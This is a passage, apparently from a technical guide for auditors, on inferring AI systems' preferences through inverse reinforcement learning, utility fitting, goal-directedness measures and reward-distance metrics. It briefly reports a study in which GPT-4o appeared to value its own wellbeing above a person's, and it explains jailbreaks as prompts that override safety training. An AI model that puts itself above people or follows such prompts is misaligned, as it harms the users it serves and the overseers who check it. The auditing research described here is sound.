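Worst-case results don't show how large the error usually is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an empirical study in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models led to smaller ones. This is some reason not to abandon IRL. However, the improvements the paper reviews mostly correct for human tendencies, such as risk aversion and hyperbolic discounting (in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows), and an AI system may have quite different tendencies.

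Research shows that a wrong list of the available options can be catastrophic for inferring preferences. If a hidden system prompt requires a chat model to include disclaimers, an observer who thinks the model was free to leave them out will infer that it prefers to include them.

### Learners and imperfect demonstrators

An AI system may still be learning while someone observes it, for instance if an auditor collects replies from successive checkpoints of a training run. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards it receives. They had people in mind, such as a viewer still discovering which films they like, but the results apply to any learner that meets the paper's assumptions.

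One assumption is that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average regret per step goes to zero over time. Regret is the total reward that the best fixed action would have earned, minus what the learner earned. The observer can then do nearly as well as the best action by always predicting the learner's previous action, and the total loss from doing so exceeds the learner's regret by at most 1.

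The observer can't recover the rest of the reward function. Suppose the chat model always pads. It has no regret if padding earns 1 and everything else earns 0, but also if all three kinds of reply earn 1/3. No amount of watching will reveal which is true. An auditor therefore learns very little, since copying the last action reveals nothing beyond the behaviour itself. The no-regret assumption also rules out a model that prefers brevity but never learns to be brief.

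An observer can learn more from a Boltzmann-rational learner, because its mistakes are informative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(α · its current estimate of that action's reward), and that its estimates converge on the true rewards. The observer counts how often each action occurs, takes the logarithms of the frequencies, subtracts their average and divides by α. If 60% of replies are padded, 30% are direct and 10% are refusals, and α is 1, this gives rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96 respectively.

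The observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps if the learner's estimates improve fast enough, the observer knows α, and every action has occurred at least once. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so it is weak for a model that almost never refuses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture similar guarantees for other measures of error.

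*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes no formula for mistakes. The observer instead specifies an upper limit ε on how far a demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible, and keeps every reward function under which the shortfall is within that limit. With several demonstrators, each has its own limit, and the observer keeps only the functions that satisfy all of them. The paper requires rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which gives the limit a fixed scale.

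For the chat model's 30% direct, 60% padded and 10% refusing replies, four candidate rewards give these shortfalls:

| Reward for direct, padded, refusal | Best possible | Model's average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.5, the auditor would rule out the reward given only for direct answers, but not the milder preference for them. With a limit of 0.7, all four rewards would remain possible. No limit can exclude the reward that gives all replies the same value, so Kim and colleagues need extra criteria to avoid selecting it.

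A second demonstrator can narrow the set of possible reward functions. Suppose that with more time to reason, the same model answers directly 80% of the time, pads 15% and refuses 5%. If the auditor limits the shortfall to 0.2 for these replies and 0.7 for the original ones, the function that rewards only padding is ruled out, because its shortfall in the new replies is 0.85. The function that rewards only direct answers remains possible. This result depends on the auditor's decision to trust the slower replies more.

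The method assumes that the declared limits are correct, or at least don't exclude the true reward, instead of assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. To identify the reward, it also needs either some mixture of demonstrators that comes close to optimal behaviour, or a set of demonstrators varied enough that every seriously wrong reward violates someone's limit. Kim and colleagues construct cases where their method gets arbitrarily close to the right set of rewards while maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error.

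It is hard to see where an auditor would get the limits. An employer may know roughly how skilled each human demonstrator is, but an AI system's shortfall depends on the reward the auditor is trying to find. It is probably safest to report how the conclusion changes as the limit changes.

### More than one reward

Sometimes a system's choices look like mistakes only because the observer tries to explain them with a single reward. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists several alternatives, including rewards with more than one objective and rewards that depend on the history of a task. History-dependent rewards add little for a language model within one conversation, because the situation x already includes all the text so far.

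Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate reward for each value and a set of weights for each agent:

R(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + …

The method starts from a list of relevant values and has to learn both what each value means in practice and how much each agent cares about it. It was tested in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Correlations between the values made it harder to learn how much each driver cared about each one, which is the same problem as with padding and caveats.

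For a single system with fixed weights, the sum is still one reward function, so this approach can't explain any behaviour that a single reward couldn't. It is useful for comparing systems. If two chat models share definitions of brevity and caution, an auditor can say that one gives caution twice as much weight, relative to brevity, as the other does. If a separate reward were fitted to each model, the numbers would not be comparable.

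Letting the weights depend on the context explains more behaviour. Suppose the chat model pads 90% of its answers when its system prompt makes it a customer service agent and 30% when it is a coding assistant, and otherwise answers directly. The log odds of padding are 2.20 for the customer service agent and −0.85 for the coding assistant. An auditor who pools equal numbers of replies from each and ignores the system prompt will find 60% padding and log odds of 0.41, a mild preference for padding that fits neither persona.

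One remedy is to fit a separate reward for each persona, but the observer has to stop dividing the data at some point. The same persona may pad its answers less for experts, or less in the second half of a conversation. Each division improves the fit but leaves less data for each reward. If the observer keeps dividing, every prompt eventually gets its own reward, under which whatever the model does scores best. This is the maximiser in Armstrong and Mindermann's table, and it gives no basis for predicting behaviour on a new prompt. An auditor can guard against dividing too finely by choosing the contexts before seeing the results.

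Even a clear difference in behaviour between contexts has more than one explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a switch, such as a drug or coercive brain surgery, that changes a person's behaviour. The new behaviour is consistent with the person rationally pursuing new preferences, but also with the person having the same preferences as before and the switch overriding their ability to act on them.

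A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. If a chat model normally refuses a dangerous request but complies after a jailbreak, its preferences may depend on the prompt, or the prompt may have stopped it from acting on a preference for refusing. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the jailbreak an override if the resulting behaviour scores badly on the model's reward function, but this requires first deciding what that reward function is. An auditor can avoid that decision by reporting the inferred preferences separately for each kind of prompt, without claiming that any of them are the model's true preferences.

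## Testing whether a single set of preferences describes the system

Fitting software returns a reward function for any set of choices, even choices made by coin flip. So before writing about "the system's preferences", an auditor needs evidence that one ranking of the options accounts for the choices, and that the ranking stays the same when irrelevant details change.

### Cycles

Preferences are transitive if a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose the chat model compares finished drafts and picks the direct draft over the padded one, the padded one over a refusal, and the refusal over the direct one. No reward function can explain all three choices unless at least one was an error, because the direct draft would otherwise have to score higher than itself.

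A few cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, are only weak evidence that a system lacks a single set of preferences. A system that flipped a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time. A system with one fixed reward also produces cycles if its choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, drafts with rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 form a cycle in 22% of cases, and drafts with rewards of 0, 3 and 6 do so in 0.4%. A high cycle rate may therefore mean only that the system is nearly indifferent. To test this, the auditor can repeat each comparison many times and look for cycles among the majority choices.

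Several studies have counted cycles in language models' judgments of answer quality. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out some triples that could not have formed a cycle. This raises its rates, so they aren't directly comparable with rates over all triples.

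*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles can also come from a system that switches between consistent rankings. For example, the chat model might rank direct above padded above refusal in half its conversations, and padded above refusal above direct in the other half. If the auditor asks about each pair in a separate conversation, the earlier cycle, in which direct beats padded, padded beats refusal and refusal beats direct, appears with probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 25%. Coin flips would produce cycles equally often, but the model's choices are far from random, since padded beats refusal every time and all the cycles run in the same direction. A mixture of two rankings would predict these choices better than any single ranking.

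### Order and wording

A preference should not depend on which option comes first. Suppose the chat model favours the direct draft over the padded one by 2 in log odds, but also has a bias of 3 towards whichever draft comes first. The log odds of choosing the direct draft are then 5 (a probability of 99%) when it comes first and −1 (27%) when it comes second.

Many researchers average the two percentages, which here gives 63% and an inferred gap of 0.54. Averaging the log odds instead recovers the true gap, (5 − 1) / 2 = 2. If the bias were 10, the model would pick whichever draft came first almost every time, and no realistic sample would be large enough to detect the gap.

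An auditor needs to compare the effect of rewording with sampling noise. If the model picks the direct draft in 60 of 100 trials under one wording and 45 of 100 under another, the 15-point difference is about twice its standard error of 7 points. This suggests that the wording matters, but an auditor who tries twenty wordings should expect about one difference this large by chance.

### Contexts

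To check stability across contexts, an auditor can fit a separate reward in each and compare the rankings. Suppose that as a coding assistant the chat model ranks coding first, then translation, poetry and data entry, and that as a customer service agent it swaps the first two and the last two. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is

1 − 6 · (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (4 · 15) = 0.6

where each 1 is a squared change in rank. Whether 0.6 is low depends on how well two fits in the same context agree. If they correlate at 0.95, the context matters. If they also correlate at 0.6, the auditor needs more data.

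*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) applies this test to language models. It reports that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment context, and therefore refits utilities separately in each context for outcomes involving money, animals, human lives and AI systems.

### Held-out choices and simpler rules

A utility function (the economists' term for a reward over outcomes) should predict choices that weren't used to fit it, and do so better than a simpler rule. Suppose a fitted utility function correctly predicts 170 of 200 held-out choices between drafts, while the rule "pick the shorter draft" predicts 168. The utility function's extra weights then barely improve prediction. If the rule predicted only 140, the utility function would be worth keeping.

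The comparison also needs to account for mistakes. Abels and colleagues allow for "uniform lapses", a fixed chance that the model ignores the options and chooses at random. With a lapse rate of 10%, a model picks the worse of two options at least 5% of the time, however strongly it prefers the better one. If the true gap in utility were 10, a Bradley–Terry fit without lapses would estimate it at about 2.9.

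Predicting which option a system prefers is easier than predicting by how much. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to state preferences as amounts of money. If someone would pay $30 for a blender and $20 for a toaster, they should be indifferent between the blender and the toaster plus $10. An answer of $18 instead of $10 would be inconsistent with the two prices, even though it still ranks the blender above the toaster. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were estimating a person's preferences rather than their own, but the same test would work on either.

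### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim that language models have a single set of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times, in both orders, and averaged the results.

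With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs, fitted a utility function, and then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities or had appeared in few comparisons.

They used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

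P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. With standard deviations of 0.3, it picks x 99% of the time. Unlike Bradley–Terry, this model can treat some outcomes as harder to judge than others. It can't represent a cycle among majority choices, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more often.

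More capable models fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As scores rose, models chose more decisively, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately, and cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Decisiveness alone would reduce the noise in the cycle rate, but a decisive system with no underlying order would still produce many cycles. Together, these results are good evidence that these models rank the outcomes consistently in this format.

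The utilities had other properties that economists expect of a rational chooser. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, came closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, more accurately for larger models.

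A model could produce these results without having goals of its own. Most people would rank poverty reduction above an asteroid strike, and a system that scored descriptions by how pleasant they sound would also pass the test for cycles. A useful test would compare how well the model's choices are predicted by its fitted utilities and by a simpler measure, such as a sentiment score for each outcome or the average ranking from other models. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of capable models resemble one another, and suggest shared training data as the cause, so the average ranking might predict the choices well. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations show that even perfectly coherent choices can't establish that a system favours what it chooses.

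### Exchange rates

The most widely discussed results concern the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for that country. Two groups have equal value when their curves give the same utility. If both countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂) / a). GPT-4o would, by this method, trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

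The exponential makes these exchange rates very sensitive to the gap between b₁ and b₂. If a is 0.3 and the gap is 0.69, the rate is ten to one. If a new wording halves the gap, the rate falls to 3.2 to one, although the gap has changed by only about 0.35 on a scale where the fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3.

This may explain why the utilities passed the robustness checks. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the phrasing and the option labels, and put software engineering logs before the question. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated highly across all these versions. But a correlation over outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and a free kayak can stay high while the exchange rate between two countries changes severalfold. An auditor who wants to report an exchange rate should check that the rate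 itself is stable.

The software logs were also a mild test of context, because they gave the model no reason to change its preferences. Other prompts in the same work changed the utilities much more. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as a particular politician, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. A one-line instruction was enough to replace most of the ranking, so the utilities describe the model together with its prompt.

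### The missing neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o but changed the permitted answers. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model favoured some of the 11 countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

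Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, writing that the model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, even though its many choices show a preference. Both readings fit the data. Developers train models to say that all lives are equal, so a neutral answer may only reflect that training. But the forced-choice ranking may reflect only a negligible difference in preference or an arbitrary way of breaking ties.

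A clearer test would offer unequal numbers of lives along with a neutral answer. A system that really traded ten American lives for one Japanese life would save one Japanese person over five Americans, while one that valued them equally would save the five. If GPT-4o still chose "no preference", it would be declining to compare lives at all, so neither exchange rate would describe it.

The neutral answer matters for other models and topics too. Across the 24 models that Mahajan and colleagues tested, the share of neutral answers to the abstract questions ranged from 48.2% to 100%. In concrete dilemmas, Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept choosing a side. An auditor therefore can't assume that a format that suits one model will suit another.

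Mazeika and colleagues infer that one kind of order effect expresses indifference. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it picked "A" whichever option was listed first, but it always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. The researchers report that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better.

A position bias would produce the same results. The model would pick "A" whenever the gap between the options was smaller than the bias, and averaging would improve the fit by removing the effect of position. The example shows that the money affects the choice, and that the difference in attractiveness between $3,000 and the car is too small to overcome the bias. It doesn't show that the two are equally attractive.

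### Later tests of the same claim

In other experiments, Khan and colleagues found that small changes in method could matter more than the differences being measured. They gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for a number instead of a phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

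They also had models compare cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. For letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook, asking for reasons before the rating shifted the average by 0.77 on a normalised scale, while changing the number of points on the rating scale shifted it by only 0.07. But asking for reasons gives the model more computation before it answers, so an auditor might reasonably treat answers with and without reasoning as two contexts and report both.

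The central result of *Utility Engineering* has held up better than the exchange rates. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices in each of four domains (religions, animal species, countries and policies). The worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9% of held-out choices, and the choices passed checks for transitivity. Choices between religions were the easiest to predict, at 98.6% on average, and choices between policies were the hardest, at 92.1%. However, the utilities did not predict how hard the models worked for an outcome.

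*STONIC* (2026) found a similar inconsistency between formats in a larger comparison. The values a model endorsed in isolation predicted its choices between conflicting values in only ten of 35 model configurations. The order of the options also affected choices. The study concludes that the data support claims about behaviour in each format, but don't yet support a single set of values across formats. Overall, the evidence suggests that many models have a consistent ranking when they answer one kind of question, but that this ranking may not govern the rest of their behaviour.

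### Changing the utilities by training

If a utility function did govern a model's behaviour, changing it would be a direct way to make the model safer. Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger Llama model played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. If four of the six chose outcome A, the target was a 67% chance of answering "A". They fine-tuned the smaller model towards these targets, with a penalty for changing its internal activations on ordinary text.

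The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open-ended questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. Mazeika and colleagues also report less political bias on a separate set of policies.

Most of the outcomes in the test questions also appeared in the training questions. There were 373 outcomes and 10,196 training questions, so each outcome appeared in about 55 of them on average. The rise in agreement therefore shows that the model learned a ranking of these outcomes, but it is weaker evidence about how the model ranks new ones. The result on policies is more encouraging. Given Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, though, an auditor would also want to know whether the retrained model acted differently when no one asked it to choose between "A" and "B".

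### Agents and devices

Having a coherent ranking of outcomes is different from acting to bring one of them about. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, one treating it as a device and the other as an agent. A device maps what it observes directly to an action, as in "turn right at a wall". An agent acts to achieve a goal, with some errors. The comparison draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

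The method calculates how probable the observed actions are under a mixture of possible devices and under a mixture of possible agents. With equal prior probabilities,

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A mouse has cheese on its left in five trials and on its right in five, and it goes towards the cheese in four of the five trials on each side. The agent explanation has one unknown, the mouse's error rate. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of this exact sequence is 1 / (11 × 45) = 1/495, where 45 is the number of ways to place two errors in ten trials. The device explanation has two unknowns, a separate error rate for each position of the cheese, and the probability of the same sequence is 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the mouse is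 an agent is 900 / (900 + 495), or 65%.

If the mouse instead goes right every time, that behavior has a probability of 1/36 under the device explanation and 1/2,772 under the agent explanation. The probability that the mouse is an agent falls to about 1%, although it still gets the cheese in half the trials.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving among coloured balloons in a small grid. The devices reacted to the last move and the square ahead, and the agents sought one of the four balloons. The numbers below are negative log probabilities, so the lower number in each row marks the better explanation.

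| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Indirect route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another scored 64.5 when described as a device and 92.1 when described as an agent with a single goal, where lower scores are better. When the researchers allowed the agent to switch goals, its score improved to 30.3. As with the chat model's two personas, one goal was not enough to describe the behaviour.

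### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function, they construct the most random policy at each level of success, choose the one that best predicts the system, and measure its advantage over a uniform guess:

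MEG = max over these policies of E[log π(action) − log(1 / number of actions)]

For the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best of these policies does the same. Its average log probability is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has a log probability of log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The mouse that always goes right has a MEG of zero, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict the mouse's choice.

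The chat model can also score 0.19. Suppose half of its users ask for brief answers and half for full ones, and it pads 30% of its answers to the first group and 90% to the second. If we count a padded answer as full, its answers match the request 80% of the time. A model that padded 60% of its answers regardless of the request would match half the time and score zero.

MEG doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function, but it can't distinguish pursuit from avoidance. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a researcher could give such a policy a negative score.

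When the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on an agent that had to reach a goal in a grid without stepping off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell because the goal became easier to reach. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal square and so appeared to want only that one. An auditor could similarly conclude that a system wants only one outcome when it finds several acceptable and always takes the easiest.

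The choice of what counts as an outcome matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. The outcome has to be something the text affects, such as whether a program runs or whether a user gets a response of the length they asked for. The goal-directedness score can also change when the system encounters different situations, even if its policy stays the same.

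*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites technical and conceptual problems with this definition and argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues partly agree, since they describe their probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's prior knowledge. The measures can still be useful, because an auditor who names the possible goals and outcomes before collecting data can find that none of those goals predicts the behaviour.

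Research on language models has mostly used goals that the researchers supply. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures whether a model uses its abilities fully in pursuit of a given goal. It estimates those abilities from subtasks, to distinguish a model that can take careful measurements but doesn't from one that can't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes an agent's environment, adds further goals and looks for the goals in the model's activations. Both approaches can show how well a model pursues an assigned task, but detecting an unassigned goal is harder because the auditor has to guess the goal first.

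### What a failed test permits

A system that fails one of these tests may still have consistent preferences in a narrower domain. If the chat model's choices are transitive and stable when drafts differ in length, but change with every rewording when drafts differ in tone, the auditor can report a preference about length and leave tone out. The domain can also be a type of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A report on those models could cover advice and refusals without making claims about task performance.

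If the choices pass every test within each context but the rankings differ between contexts, a context-dependent reward describes the system better. The auditor should then say which contexts the data covered, because the fitted reward does not give a ranking for a new context. If the rankings change and nothing visible in the prompt explains why, a mixture of reward functions may still describe the system. For example, the auditor could report that the model ranks brevity first in about 70% of conversations and completeness first in the rest, but could not predict which ranking the model will follow in the next conversation.

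Sometimes an auditor should conclude that no reward function describes the choices. If the rule "pick the first option" predicts held-out choices as well as the fitted utility does, or if a model gives neutral answers whenever they are allowed, the fitted utility is not useful as a measure of preferences. The auditor can still report what the model did, such as choosing the first option in 82% of pairs or padding 60% of its answers. Those frequencies may be enough to show that the model needs fixing, without any claim about its preferences.

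## Checking whether the inferred reward predicts new behaviour

A reward function can fit every choice an auditor has collected and still be wrong about the next one. The auditor can check for this by using the reward function to predict behaviour that wasn't used to fit it. A correct prediction is stronger evidence for the reward function the more the new behaviour differs from the old, and if a simpler model would not have predicted it.

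### Four tests, from weak to strong

| New behaviour | What success rules out | Baselines to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices of the same kind | A fit to noise | Past frequencies and simple rules |
| New topics and prompts | A pattern specific to the sampled topics | A copy trained on the same transcripts |
| Changed incentives or environments | A habit that looked like pursuit of the reward | The same copy, and a prediction of no change |
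| Any of these, predicted in advance | An explanation adjusted to suit the result | The same baselines, also fixed in advance |

The chat model pads its answer to a harmless question 60% of the time, answers directly 30% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. Even a perfect reward function could predict at most 60% of these replies correctly, by always predicting padding, and anyone who had noticed that padding is common could do the same. A better test scores the predicted probabilities, for example by averaging −log P over the replies that occur, where lower is better. Equal probabilities for the three kinds of reply score 1.10, and the true probabilities score 0.90, the best possible average. But a table of past frequencies also scores 0.90 on a question it already covers, so even a perfect reward function can do no better than the table on repeats of old prompts.

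Direct imitation is a stronger rival. The auditor fine-tunes another model on the target system's transcripts and uses its probabilities as predictions. The copy doesn't have to express everything through a few features, so it will often predict familiar kinds of choices better than an inferred reward. The reward may still be worth having if it comes close, because people can read a list of ten weights. (An auditor who can run the target system on a new prompt doesn't need a prediction to learn what it will do. In that case the prediction only tests the explanation.)

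Holding out whole topics is a harder test than holding out random choices, which cover the same topics as the rest of the sample. If a reward fitted to cookery and tax questions also predicts that the system will pad its answers to medical ones, the preference for padding isn't specific to cookery and tax. A model that imitates the system's choices well may also pass this test.

Habits and goals lead to different predictions when the environment changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze in which a simulated agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal, and a second maze with the wall in a different position. Policies trained in the first maze run straight into the wall in the second. A reward for reaching the goal explains their paths through the first maze well, but wrongly predicts that they will go round the wall in the second,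 where they repeat their old movements.

Changing the incentives can also make an inferred reward fail to predict behaviour. A reward fitted to Claude Sonnet 4's free sessions in Tagliabue and Dung's experiment would have failed once the criticism room paid the most coins, because the model then read more criticism. The observer could afterwards add a term for coins and fit both sets of sessions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that some such addition is always available, so the revised reward has to predict new behaviour before we can trust it.

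Registering predictions in advance prevents this kind of repair. Before collecting the behaviour, the auditor writes down the reward, the behavioural model, the prompts, the predicted probabilities and the result that would count as failure. Suppose the fitted reward favours padding over a direct answer by 0.69 in log odds, and favours obeying a request about format by 1.10. Nobody in the sample asked for a one-sentence answer. When someone does, the two preferences conflict, and the log odds of padding are 0.69 − 1.10 = −0.41, or a probability of 40%. A copy trained on the same transcripts predicts 55%. If the model then pads 43 of 100 such answers, the result is about 15 times as probable under the reward's prediction as under the copy's. This comparison is valid only if the auditor fixed the 1.10 before seeing the result.

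### Why distance and correlation mislead

Researchers who trained the target system can also compare the inferred reward directly with the training reward. Outside auditors rarely know the training reward, so Gleave and colleagues suggest that they compare rewards inferred by different methods and put more trust in those that cluster together. This helps less if the methods share a behavioural model, since they will then share its errors.

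The numerical distance between the two reward functions doesn't show how similar their preferences are, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains. Multiplying a reward function by 100 puts it far from the original without changing any preference, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for padding are very close but express opposite preferences.

Correlation ignores scale and added constants, so it avoids both mistakes. It can still be high when two rewards disagree about the best outcome:

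| | Direct | Padded | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Inferred reward | 9 | 10 | 0 |

These rewards have a correlation of 0.98, mostly because both put refusals far below everything else. Yet a system that maximised the training reward would never pad, while one that maximised the inferred reward always would. Padding lowers the training reward by only one point out of ten, so the difference may not matter to someone who wants a usable reward, but it matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know whether the system favours padding.

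Correlation can also be low when two rewards produce identical behaviour. In the three-position corridor, potential shaping changed the reward for single steps and left the agent's preferences between plans alone. Across the five possible moves, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of −0.29:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Advantage under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
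| Start to middle | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Wait at the middle | 0 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −2 | −0.19 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last column compares each move with walking straight to the goal. It is the same for both rewards, so comparing their advantages would show no difference.

### EPIC and STARC

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the method of Gleave and colleagues, removes shaping before it computes a correlation. It replaces each reward with

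C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters inside the brackets stand for positions and actions drawn at random from distributions that the observer chooses. Raising the potential of position s lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount. Subtracting the average reward for leaving s therefore cancels the change, and the term for s′ cancels the potential of the next position in the same way. If ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, the EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

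For a chat model whose replies count as single actions, the corresponding adjustment is to subtract each prompt's average reward. Log ratios leave an unknown constant in each prompt's rewards, and those constants could dominate an ordinary correlation across prompts. The adjustment doesn't fix the problem in the three-outcome example, where the distance is only 0.09.

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) also ignores how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes if the expected reward is the same. One version replaces each reward with the action's advantage under a fixed policy, as in the corridor table, averaged over where the action might lead. It then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. On the wet floor, where a step succeeds half the time, rewards of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for slipping are equivalent to rewards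 of 0 and 1, because both average 0.5. STARC therefore gives the pair a distance of zero on the wet floor, but a positive distance on the dry one. EPIC doesn't use outcome probabilities, so it gives the pair a positive distance on both floors. An auditor who wants to predict behaviour after deployment should therefore compute STARC with the probabilities that apply there.

Both methods limit regret, which here means how much of the known reward an agent loses by following the inferred one. The STARC guarantee has the form

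regret ≤ U · (best possible return − worst possible return) · distance

where U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit of the same form on the worst-case regret, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for that regret to be small. EPIC's upper limit depends on the size of the reward's numbers, which can be huge even when every policy earns nearly the same return, and EPIC has no lower limit.

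Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. In a larger simulated task, they had to estimate the distances from samples. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with a random reward at 1.38 and the original reward's exact opposite at 1.71. Skalse and Abate note that on a scale from 0 to 1, almost all pairs of rewards lie close to 0.5, so two rewards at a distance of 0.4 are not much more alike than unrelated ones.

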